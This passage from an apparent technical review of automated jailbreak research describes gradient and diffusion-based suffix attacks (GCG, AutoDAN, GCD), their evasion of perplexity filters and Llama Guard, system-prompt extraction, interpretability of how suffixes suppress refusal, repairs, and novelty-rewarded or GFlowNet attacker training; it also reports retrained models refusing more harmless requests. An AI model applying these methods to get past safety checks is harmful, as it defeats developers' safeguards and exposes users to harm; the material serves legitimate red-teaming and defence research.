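GCG optimises the opening of the reply, so it can favour a prompt that doesn't cause a real failure. The model may produce the target phrase and then avoid the question. A judge that only looks for typical words of refusal counts these replies as successes. Tan and colleagues measured a success rate of 93% on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B with such a judge, but 63% when GPT-4o judged the answers. Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 replies by hand and found a smaller gap, with searches for refusal phrases overstating success by 9 to 15 percentage points.

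The search can also overlook a harmful answer that begins differently. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of both errors in attacks on Llama 3 8B. The full method always obtained the exact opening, but a classifier judged only 85% of the final answers harmful. A simplified version obtained the opening for 42% of requests and a harmful answer for 65%, so at least 23% of requests produced a harmful answer without the exact opening.

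Some failures, such as a reply that handles a grieving user badly or an answer with a subtle bias, have no characteristic opening. Testers can choose another target when they know what they are looking for. Zhu and colleagues, for example, had their algorithm aim for the first 16 tokens of a chatbot's hidden instructions. Their attacks on Vicuna-7B revealed the instructions in 96% of cases, compared with 2% for simply asking.

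The fixed phrase also makes the diversity of the strings misleading. Two GCG runs with different random starts can produce strings that share no words, even though both runs aim for the same kind of opening and both strings may exploit the same weakness.

### Readable gradient attacks

AutoDAN, the method of Zhu and colleagues, builds its suffix from left to right, much as a language model writes. For each new token, it first makes a shortlist from a combined score:

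w₁ × (gradient towards the target phrase) + ln p(token | text so far).

The second term favours tokens that read naturally. AutoDAN then scores the shortlisted tokens again, using the actual probability of the target phrase instead of the gradient, and samples one, favouring high scores. The balance between the two aims shifts automatically with the number of words that would read naturally. Only a few do after "the United", so readability largely determines the choice, but hundreds do after "in the", and the algorithm can choose the one that helps the attack most.

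Zhu and colleagues optimised suffixes on 25 requests against Vicuna-7B and tested them on 25 others, with a filter that would flag 10% of ordinary prompts.

| Method | Perplexity of suffix | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity term | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88% | 88% |

AutoDAN's readable suffixes succeeded about eight percentage points less often than GCG's without a filter, but 88 points more often with one. Readability also helped when the algorithm had only one request to learn from, with AutoDAN's suffixes working on 78% of other requests and GCG's on 44%. When optimised only on Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 on 59% of requests and to GPT-4 on 29%, compared with 13% and 0% for GCG's.

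AutoDAN started without examples of human jailbreaks but produced some of the same tricks, including fictional settings, foreign languages and computer code. This makes its attacks more realistic than GCG's and easier to understand. It may also make them less useful for coverage, since people and attacker models already try these kinds of attack. Zhu and colleagues give examples of the strategies but don't count how often each appeared, so it is hard to tell how much coverage AutoDAN would add.

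Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD), the method of Turbal and colleagues, tests many swaps, as GCG does, but replaces the gradient with a diffusion language model. Such a model fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so it can suggest a natural replacement anywhere in a prompt. GCD starts with 80 blanks. At each step it picks a quarter of the positions, takes the diffusion model's 32 most likely tokens for each, and tests a sample of them. Before each test, the diffusion model quickly fills in any remaining blanks so that the target model receives a complete prompt. GCD then keeps the swap with the best combined score for producing the target phrase and for readability. It needs the target model's token probabilities but not its gradients.

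The researchers tested it on 48 harmful requests. In the last column, the attack also had to get past Llama Guard, which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. GCD included the classifier's verdict in its loss.

| Target model | No attack | GCG | GCD | GCD with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 69% | 98% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
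| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 71% | 65% |

A perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate to zero on all four models and didn't affect GCD's. Mistral's compliance rate was high even without an attack. Eddoubi and colleagues report that attacks transferred from other models worked on 31% to 59% of requests against a Mistral model of the same size, but much of this may be ordinary compliance.

The comparison favours GCD, however. Turbal and colleagues gave every method one hour per attack and compressed the target models to 4-bit precision. The compression seems to hurt GCG, which succeeded on 25% of requests against the uncompressed Llama 3 8B but on none against the compressed version. GCD also had a second phase, which collected several working attacks, used a judge to score the full answers, and submitted the most promising one. The sample of 48 requests is also small. On the full list of 98,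 GCD's success rate against Llama 3 70B was 83% rather than 71%.

GCD therefore shows that a readable attack can be very successful, but not that attacks lose nothing by being readable. When the researchers removed the perplexity term, average perplexity rose from 78 to 949 and the success rate with the filter fell from 85% to 17%. They report this test only with the filter on, so it doesn't show whether the less readable attacks would have worked better without one. GCD also considers only words to which the diffusion model assigns a high probability in context, which rules out most of the strings that GCG can reach. An attacker can still use those strings against a product with no perplexity filter, and a tester who relied on GCD alone would probably never try them.

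## Why unreadable suffixes work: studies of the model's internals

People often call GCG's suffixes uninterpretable, which can mean three things: the text makes no sense to a reader, nobody knows what it does to the model to cause the failure, or the finding suggests no general fix, so the developer can only block strings one at a time. A developer can tolerate an unreadable string if someone knows what it does and how to stop it.

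Several groups have studied why these suffixes work by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Their research explains much of how the suffixes affect small open models and has led to some partial fixes, but the suffixes themselves remain almost as unreadable as before.

### Structure in the gibberish

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token prompts that make a model produce a sentence chosen in advance. They tested two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, with 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and AdvBench. These prompts were used on their own, whereas a jailbreak suffix follows a readable request.

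The optimised prompts had some structure, although they looked random. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained tokens such as "wiki", which never appeared in the sentences, and those for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The models had probably learned to associate these words with a style of writing. Cherepanova and Zou also measured conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token given the one before it. It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the optimised prompts and 12.06 for ordinary prompts, so by this measure the optimised prompts were about a fifth of the way from random strings to ordinary prompts.

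The working prompts were also fragile. Deleting or replacing one token made more than 70% of them fail, and deleting the punctuation made 97% fail.

On every model, GCG succeeded more often when the target was a harmful sentence from AdvBench (42% to 81%) than when it was a harmless one from Wikipedia (30% to 71%). Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training doesn't extend to such strange inputs. But they also found that collections of predictable sentences were generally easier targets, and the AdvBench sentences were fairly predictable, which may explain part of the result.

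In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) optimised strings to have the same effect on a model as ordinary prompts. Where they could check the training data, the optimised strings relied more on rare tokens than ordinary prompts did. In both kinds of prompt, one token, often a punctuation mark, usually had far more influence than the rest. Simple classifiers could use the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds with high accuracy, even though both led to similar output.

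Unreadable text can carry a precise meaning. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of ordinary sentences that two small models could translate back. They then gave five other models, including GPT-4o, garbled passages about invented things and asked questions in plain English. The models answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% for the original passages and 54% for passages with the words shuffled and symbols inserted. For simple arithmetic stories, they answered 54% correctly with the garbled versions, 88% with the originals and 27% with the shuffled versions.

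However, Duan and colleagues built their strings to encode a known sentence, whereas a jailbreak suffix has no original sentence to recover. None of this work would let a person read a jailbreak suffix, so any explanation has to come from what the suffix does inside the model.

### The refusal direction

At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation vector with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Ball and colleagues use these vectors to define a refusal direction, v, at a chosen layer:

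v = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests).

Researchers measure the activations at the last token, when the model has read the whole request. Adding the direction v to the activations can make a model refuse a harmless request, and removing it can make the model answer a harmful one. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed it from four models, and the share of harmful answers rose sharply in each. The direction therefore helps cause refusals in these models.

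A suffix changes the activation from a to a′. Ball and colleagues define its push away from refusal as

push = (a · v) − (a′ · v).

They also measure the orthogonal shift, how far the activation moves at right angles to v. For a two-dimensional example, suppose v is (1, 0), the request alone gives an activation of (8, 1), and adding the suffix changes it to (3, 4). The push is 8 − 3 = 5, and the orthogonal shift is 4 − 1 = 3.

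For each model, Ball and colleagues took 10,000 suffixes, 100 made for each of 100 requests, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. They then fitted statistical models to predict which of the 990,000 combinations would succeed. The table gives the marginal R², the share of the variation explained by the measured quantities alone, not by unmeasured differences in how easy the requests are or how strong the suffixes are. The last column combines the push, the orthogonal shift and how strongly the request by itself activates the refusal direction.

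| Model | Similarity of meaning between requests | The three activation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.048 | 0.688 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.000 | 0.495 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.035 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.008 | 0.194 |

Similarity of meaning explains almost nothing about whether a suffix succeeds. Of the three activation measures, the push usually matters most. When it was considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2. When all three measures were considered together, the push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own activation of the refusal direction mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, and its sign varied between models.

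This may explain why some suffixes fail on the request they were made for but work on others. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation along v is above 3, and a suffix pushes it down by 4. If the suffix was made for a request that starts at 9, the activation falls only to 5 and the model still refuses. With another request that starts at 6, it falls to 2 and the model complies. In reality, the push varies with the request and the threshold is less sharp.

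The comparison in the table unfairly favors the activation measures. A tester can compare the meanings of two requests before trying any attack, but can measure the push only by running the model on the attack whose outcome the push is supposed to predict. A suffix that worked for a different reason might still lower the activity along v, because the model was about to comply. The regressions can't distinguish this case from one in which lowering that activity made the attack succeed. They also explain much less for Llama 3.2, and when Ball and colleagues moved suffixes from Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few succeeded that none of the measures had a significant effect.

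### The last tokens before the reply

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) intervened in the model's computation, which gives stronger evidence about causes. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and combined every suffix with each of 741 harmful instructions to get almost 900,000 prompts. They define a suffix's universality as the share of instructions on which it works. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

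Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark the boundary. These tokens come after the suffix, so the suffix can affect the model's activations there through attention, the only part of the model that carries information from one token to another. In attention knockout, researchers block attention between two groups of tokens in every layer and see whether the behaviour changes.

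In 1,000 successful attacks, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens that precede the reply, and nearly all the attacks failed. Only some failed when they instead blocked attention from the suffix to the reply's tokens. The suffix therefore has most of its effect before the model starts to reply.

The suffix must do more than get the model to say "Sure", which is what GCG optimises for. The researchers repeated the test after starting the reply with an agreeable opening themselves, and blocking the same link still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

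Knockout shows that this link is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, the researchers used patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same harmful instruction but different suffixes, one that had failed and one that had succeeded. They ran the failed prompt again but replaced the attention outputs at the fixed tokens with those from the successful run. In most pairs the model now complied, even though the successful suffix was not in its prompt. Also copying the outputs for the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate only slightly.

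### How the suffix crowds out the request

The attention output at a token is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to this sum at the last fixed token. If Y is the whole output and Y_T the contribution from a group of tokens T, then

dominance of T = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖².

The groups' dominance scores add up to 1. Suppose Y is (4, 0), and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.4, −0.5) and everything else (0.6, −0.5). The suffix then has a dominance of (3 × 4)/16 = 0.75, the request 0.10 and everything else 0.15.

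In one example, the influence of a request for help with building a bomb began to fade after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after about the fifteenth. This didn't happen when a meaningless row of punctuation replaced the suffix. The researchers also compared GCG's suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful instructions, including random words, historical facts, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak that pressed the model to cooperate. In the upper half of the layers, GCG's suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, and the request had much less influence than usual. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

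A suffix's dominance over the last tokens before the reply also helps to explain why some suffixes work so widely. A suffix that leaves little of the request in those tokens should work on many different requests. Among 350 suffixes, universality had a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 with average dominance at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The researchers picked that layer because it had the strongest relationship, though they used separate instructions to pick it.

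Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the analysis using only prompts the model had refused, because high dominance, like the push, might just result from the attack succeeding. The more universal suffixes still had higher dominance, so a suffix's strength shows in the activations even when the attack fails.

On small models, GCG's suffixes therefore work through a few tokens just before the reply, where they crowd out the request. This fits the finding that strong suffixes push the model away from refusal, since a harmful request that has been crowded out is less likely to trigger a refusal. The link is unproven, because Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes but not which directions it strengthens.

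### Repairs that follow from the cause

If an attack depends on unusually strong attention to a few tokens, a developer can weaken that attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the links from the user's text to the fixed tokens by attention score and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their strength. This requires no training, and the developer doesn't need to know which part of the message is the suffix. They tested it on three models, using about 1,500 GCG prompts for each.

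| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on a knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

The repair more than halved attack success on every model and slightly lowered scores for following ordinary instructions, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. It also worked on new strings, which a list of blocked suffixes can't do. But the attacks were designed for the unprotected models, so the results don't show how well the repair would work against an attacker who searched again with the damping in place. The repair also targets the strong dominance that distinguished GCG's suffixes from the hand-written jailbreak, so it may do less against attacks in plain language.

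To look for a weakness common to more kinds of attack, Coalson and Hong measured activity along the refusal direction under six of them: GCG, an evolutionary search, PAIR, hand-written templates, persuasion and reversed word order. All six lowered it, by as much as 83%. They conclude that refusal has a single point of failure, and they propose training models to refuse in several independent ways. Their procedure finds a refusal direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this for ten rounds, each time removing the new direction along with all the earlier ones.

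The average success rate across the six attacks and five open models fell from about 28% to 1.6%. This is a harder test than the one for damping, because the researchers reran GCG, PAIR and the evolutionary search against each retrained model. The retrained Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to only 1% of plain harmful requests even after they removed all ten directions.

It is less clear that the extra directions caused the improvement. Latent adversarial training, an existing method that teaches a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, reached 2.1%, and the difference between the two methods was not quite statistically significant. One of the six attacks, reversed word order, still succeeded 21.5% of the time on the retrained Gemma2-9B. The retraining also made four of the five models less willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. On Llama 2, the share answered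 fell from 72% to 46%.

Other work suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, of hate speech and of questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. Removing the safety direction eliminated most refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

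*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, July 2026) reports signs that the refusal signal in Llama 2 7B is spread across many layers and token positions, so a repair confined to one layer might miss much of it. The paper also reports that larger models resisted its attacks, though these used a modest computing budget.

These repairs are some evidence that developers can learn something useful from an unreadable suffix. The repairs don't depend on the particular string, but researchers have shown this only for a limited set of attacks and for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

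### Many strings, perhaps one weakness

If GCG's suffixes mostly work in the same way, thousands of different strings may expose only one weakness, which would make a large difference to any estimate of coverage. This inference follows naturally from the results of Ben-Tov and colleagues and of Ball and colleagues, though neither group set out to count kinds of failure.

A search might find 1,200 successful attacks, each with a different suffix. If a tester treats every string as a separate kind, each kind has appeared once, so the Good–Turing estimate of sample coverage is 1 − 1,200/1,200, or 0%, and the search seems to have barely begun. If the tester groups suffixes by mechanism instead, and they all use the same one, a single kind has appeared 1,200 times. The estimate is then 100%, and the search looks finished, at least for what GCG is likely to find.

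The truth is probably between these extremes. Damping left 9% to 24% of the prompts working, or roughly 16% to 39% of those that originally succeeded. Some of these may exploit a different weakness, or the damping may have been too mild to stop them. The correlation of 0.55 also leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

There is evidence that jailbreaks do not all share one mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods and trained classifiers to predict success from the activations of five open models. The classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on methods included in their training, but their average accuracy on a method left out of training was mostly below 70% and often worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit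 different features of the prompt.

A classifier's failure on a new attack method doesn't prove that the causes differ, because the classifier may have learned only superficial marks of the old methods. Different causes would still be compatible with the finding that six kinds of attack all weaken the refusal direction. For example, a suffix that crowds out the request and a story that makes the request seem innocent could lower refusal activity in different ways. Whether they count as one weakness or two depends on the repair. Damping attention to the suffix would address only the first, while training a model to refuse in several independent ways might address both.

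Another thousand suffixes from the same search will therefore probably add less coverage than a few attacks of a different type. Activations could also help testers decide when two jailbreaks are of the same kind. Testers could group attacks by how much they lower refusal activity, or by which tokens dominate just before the reply, much as Böhme's tools group software inputs.

That requires access to the weights, which outside testers of commercial models don't have. Ben-Tov and colleagues mostly analyzed a model with 2 billion parameters, and the largest model Ball and colleagues studied has 13 billion. A much larger model with different safety training may fail in other ways. Suffixes from small open models transfer poorly to recent commercial ones, so the same mechanism may not be at work there.

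## Changing what the attacker is rewarded for: curiosity and proportional sampling

Most of the trained attackers described so far were rewarded as much for repeating an old success as for finding a new one. To change this, some researchers add a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Others train the attacker to write each attack with probability proportional to its reward, so that it doesn't put all the probability on the best attack. Both approaches have produced more varied attacks than training for success alone, but both can still collapse into repeating a few attacks.

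### A bonus for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed an idea from robotics and video games, where a learning program explores more if it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the notation used earlier for DeepMind's attacker, an attack x earns

r(x) − b ln[p(x)/p₀(x)] − c ln p(x) + w₁B₁(x) + w₂B₂(x).

The first two terms are the judge's score and the KL penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, c times −ln p, where p is the probability that the attacker writes a given attack. The bonus is larger for less likely attacks. For a probability of one in ten, −ln p is 2.3, and for one in a million it is 13.8.

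The last two terms reward novelty. B₁ penalises repeated wording and is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU score against everything the attacker has written so far in training, summed over word sequences of several lengths. B₂ penalises repeated meaning and is the negative of the cosine similarity between the attack's embedding and those of earlier attacks.

The entropy bonus alone only moves the optimum. Without the novelty terms, the best attacker is

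p(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(b/(b+c)) × e^(r(x)/(b+c)).

If each family in the earlier example were a single question, with b = 0.1, adding an entropy bonus of c = 0.1 would lower the share of invisibility questions from 95% to 76%. The attacker could then repeat the same mixture forever. But the novelty terms depend on earlier attacks, so an attack becomes less rewarding as similar ones accumulate, and the best mixture keeps changing.

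Hong and colleagues used a very small attacker, the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one experiment, it added a few words to the beginning of a film review, and another copy of GPT-2 continued the text. The curious attacker got toxic continuations about as often as an attacker trained without the bonuses, but its attacks were much more varied. It was also more successful than the other attacker against two instruction-following models, Dolly-7B and a version of GPT-2. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped because successful attacks against these models were harder to find.

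They also tested simpler changes. A heavier KL penalty made the attacks more varied but less successful, and no weight they tried matched the curious attacker on both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, added some variety, but less than the novelty terms did. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the distance between embeddings but had no effect on Self-BLEU. All three bonuses together gave the most variety.

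The most quoted result is for Llama 2 7B, whose developers had trained it heavily to avoid toxic replies. The curious attacker found 196 prompts that the judge counted as successes. But some of the published examples are weak. When asked what a child can do for a parent, Llama 2 replied that children can't provide any kind of support, and the judge put the probability of toxicity at 85%. A reply denying that college football is a real activity scored 51%. Both replies are certainly failures, but they are more nonsensical than unsafe. A novelty bonus also rewards the attacker for finding new ways to cause errors in the judge's scoring.

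### When the history grows too long

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that the bonus for new meanings weakens over time. They describe the bonus as based on an attack's average similarity to all previous attacks, and a single attack hardly changes the average of a long history.

Suppose the attacker has written 100,000 attacks, and a new one has an average similarity of 0.10 to them. If the attacker then writes the new attack 1,000 times, its average similarity to the history rises only to

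(100,000 × 0.10 + 1,000 × 1) / 101,000 ≈ 0.109.

The curiosity bonus barely falls when an attack is repeated, so an attacker that finds an unusual attack can keep using it. Zhao and colleagues plotted the curiosity-driven attacker's output in two dimensions and found that it mostly drifted in one direction.

DiveR-CT compares each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once the history holds 16 copies of an attack, the average similarity to those neighbours is 1 and the bonus for repeating it is at its lowest. The attacker has to move away from everything it has already written, including its latest discovery.

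The other change concerns success. Zhao and colleagues argue that a judge's score of 0.96 isn't meaningfully better than one of 0.83, since judges are imperfect and both attacks have exposed a failure. They therefore maximise variety on condition that the average score reaches a threshold t. In training, each attack earns

variety(x) + λ × (r(x) − t),

where variety(x) stands for all the terms in the curious reward except the judge's score. The weight λ rises while the average score is below t and falls once it is above. A similar condition keeps the attacks from turning into gibberish. Because λ responds with a delay, the attacker swings between meeting the threshold and missing it, and Zhao and colleagues think these swings help to shake it out of old habits.

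This doesn't quite treat all successes equally, because the threshold applies to the average. Whenever λ is above zero, an attack that scores 0.96 still gets more reward than one that scores 0.83. But the pressure to score higher eases when the attacker succeeds often enough, which wouldn't happen with a fixed weight on success.

The researchers compared the methods at matched success rates, which is fairer than comparing a successful attacker with a varied one. The target was a small GPT-2 model that follows instructions, and every attacker made 512,000 attempts. Higher numbers in the table mean more variety. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different items in a set, scaled here to the size of the set.

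| Method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording (from Self-BLEU) | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success and KL penalty only | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, t = 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, less weight on success | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, t = 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |

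Rewarding curiosity made the attacks much more varied, and DiveR-CT added a smaller improvement. Its advantage over the curiosity method in mean distance is no larger than the variation between runs, but its Vendi score is almost 50% higher. Zhao and colleagues also tested a variant of DiveR-CT that went back to comparing each attack with the whole history. This variant had the highest mean distance, 0.41, but did worse than the standard version on the other measures of variety. An attacker trained to increase one measure of diversity can do so without becoming more diverse in other respects.

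DiveR-CT also seems to exploit the judge less. When a second judge that wasn't used in training rated the attacks, DiveR-CT kept more of its successes than the other methods. But its published successes against Llama 2 still include a request for a sarcastic speech to demoralise zombies, which the judge scored at 99%. When Zhao and colleagues switched to Llama Guard 2, a classifier that covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT began to write attacks about hacking, which it hadn't done before.

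### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers trained with novelty bonuses are still either repetitive or ineffective. Lee and colleagues trained a curious attacker like Hong and colleagues' against Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, and none of its attacks scored above 0.2. The choice of judge may explain why this differs from the 196 successes on Llama 2. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard to judge attacks on these models, and it is unlikely to rate a strange remark about children or football as harmful.

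Their alternative is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which researchers had used to propose varied molecules and biological sequences. A GFlowNet learns to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks have rewards of 4, 3 and 1, a trained GFlowNet should write them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. An attacker that maximises its average reward would write only the first.

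The reward of an attack x is

R(x) = e^(m(x)/β) × p₀(x)^(1/γ),

where m(x) is the average of ln q over several replies from the target, and q is the judge's probability that a reply is harmful. The factor p₀ favours text that the original attacker model finds natural. The constants β and γ control how steep the two factors are. With β = 1, an attack with q = 0.9 has 1.8 times the reward of one with q = 0.5, if both are equally natural. With β = 0.1, it has about 360 times the reward, so proportional sampling can be almost as greedy as maximisation.

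Training minimises what is known as the trajectory-balance loss:

L(x) = (ln Z + ln p(x) − ln R(x))².

The attacker learns the number Z along with its weights. If the loss is zero for every attack, then p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the proportional distribution, and Z is the sum of all the rewards. In the example with three attacks, Z should be 8. If the attacker writes the third attack only 1% of the time, the expression in brackets is ln 8 + ln 0.01 − ln 1 ≈ −2.5, and reducing the loss means writing that attack more often, up to 12.5% of the time.

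The first stage repeats four steps:

1. About half the time, the attacker writes a new attack, often at a randomly chosen temperature between 0.5 and 2. Otherwise it takes an old one from a store of past attacks, called a replay buffer.
2. If the attack is new, the target answers it several times and the judge scores the answers.
3. The new attack goes into the buffer with its scores. If it is both harmful and natural enough, it also goes into a permanent collection.
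4. The attacker's weights change to reduce the loss.

This stage often works poorly by itself because β and γ are hard to balance. Lee and colleagues give three attacks that the judge scored almost equally. One was a short request to disrupt a pharmacy. The other two were longer and more specific, so p₀ gave them much lower probabilities. With γ = 1, the attacker would have to write the pharmacy request more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others.

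In the second stage, the researchers therefore reset the attacker to its original weights and train it to imitate the collection. This training counts every attack equally, whether it just passed the thresholds or earned the highest reward. The GFlowNet is used to find the examples, and the finished attacker doesn't sample in proportion to reward.

### What the two stages achieved

Lee and colleagues attacked five models: GPT-2, Dolly-7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Against Llama 2, the two-stage attacker succeeded 63% of the time, with a mean embedding distance of 0.68. They then tried 1,024 attacks from each attacker trained on Gemma 2B on other models. In the table, REINFORCE is a basic form of reinforcement learning with no reward for variety.

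| Attacker | Gemma 2B (trained on) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18% | 8% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Curiosity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 15% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 27% | 52% | 68% | 67% |

The attacker trained with REINFORCE generated almost the same prompt every time, so when its attacks were tried on another model, either nearly all of them worked or nearly all failed. The two-stage attacks transferred to every model, and another set, made for Llama 2, succeeded against GPT-4o 65% of the time.

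The first stage alone did worse than few-shot prompting on every model in the table except Mistral, so most of the success came from imitating the attacks it collected. Lee and colleagues tried replacing the GFlowNet with the curious attacker, but on Llama 2 the curious attacker found nothing to collect, while the GFlowNet collected 9,021 attacks. Plain few-shot prompting would be a stronger test of whether the GFlowNet is needed. At its 8% success rate on Llama 2, about 110,000 attempts would give a collection of the same size, and training on that collection would closely resemble DeepMind's supervised method of 2022. The few-shot collection might be less varied, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it would be.

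The first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second only two, while the curiosity-driven attacker took more than four days. For a new target, a tester can retest the stored attacks, keep those that work and repeat only the second stage.

Lee and colleagues also trained copies of Gemma 2B, each to refuse the attacks from one method. The copy trained on the two-stage attacks resisted the attackers trained by other forms of reinforcement learning, but none of the other copies resisted the two-stage attacks. In a small test reported in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) found that the two-stage method still works on newer models. Their attacker succeeded 8% of the time after learning from example attacks and 79% after both GFlowNet stages, and the average similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

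### The same optimum by another route

The optimum for a KL-penalised attacker also has an exponential form, p₀(x)e^(r(x)/b). If γ = 1, b = β and the judge's reward is r = ln q, this is the same distribution the GFlowNet aims for, so it isn't obvious why one method should produce more variety than the other.

The two even learn in the same way from text the attacker has just written. Let f(x) = ln p(x) − ln R(x), which measures how much too often the attacker writes x. Putting in R(x) = p₀(x)e^(r(x)/b) and multiplying by −b gives

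−b f(x) = r(x) − b ln[p(x)/p₀(x)],

and the right-hand side is the KL-penalised reward. A pairwise version of the GFlowNet loss, described below, makes an attack more likely when its f is below average, which means when its KL-penalised reward is above average. Reinforcement learning does the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a known form of reinforcement learning that rewards entropy.

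Ordinary policy-gradient methods, including PPO, which Hong and colleagues used, learn from what the current attacker writes. A good attack with a probability of one in 100,000 therefore has almost no influence on training, as in the earlier analysis of ties. The GFlowNet loss is valid for text from any source, so an attacker can explore at a high temperature and learn from the results without correcting for how they were sampled.

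A replay buffer helps the attacker retain rare attacks. An attacker trained only on its current output may find a rare attack, fail to write it again for 100,000 attempts, and forget it. With a buffer, the same attack can be used in training many times, and each time the loss raises its probability towards its proportional share. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of a natural way to reuse old attacks as the main weakness of PPO with a novelty bonus.

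This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it, because Lee and colleagues changed the loss, the exploration, the replay and the final stage together. Even if the explanation is right, a steep reward could still reduce a GFlowNet's variety. When they varied β, success in the first stage rose only when variety fell, and vice versa. The second stage made the choice of β much less important.

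### Noisy judges and gibberish

Proportional sampling can produce mostly attacks with mediocre rewards if there are enough of them, a problem that reward maximisation largely avoids. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, note that judges tend to give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3. If that score is the reward, a perfect attack is only about four times as likely as any one gibberish string. Because gibberish strings vastly outnumber sensible attacks, even a flawless proportional sampler would produce almost entirely gibberish. The attackers that Kwon and colleagues trained on the judge's score alone found no successful attacks.

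Noise is another problem, because the same attack can get different replies. If the judge's score for a single reply falls from 0.5 to 0.01, ln q changes by 3.9, and with β = 0.1, ln R changes by 39. Errors in Z affect every attack at once. If the attacker's estimate of Z is too low, the loss tends to make the attacks it is currently writing more likely and all others less likely.

Stable-GFlowNet removes Z by comparing attacks in pairs:

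L(x₁, x₂) = (ln[p(x₁)/p(x₂)] − ln[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])².

The loss is zero for all pairs only if every probability is proportional to its reward, so the optimum doesn't change. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise. It replaces the factor p₀ with a pass/fail test of fluency based on the least likely tokens in the attack.

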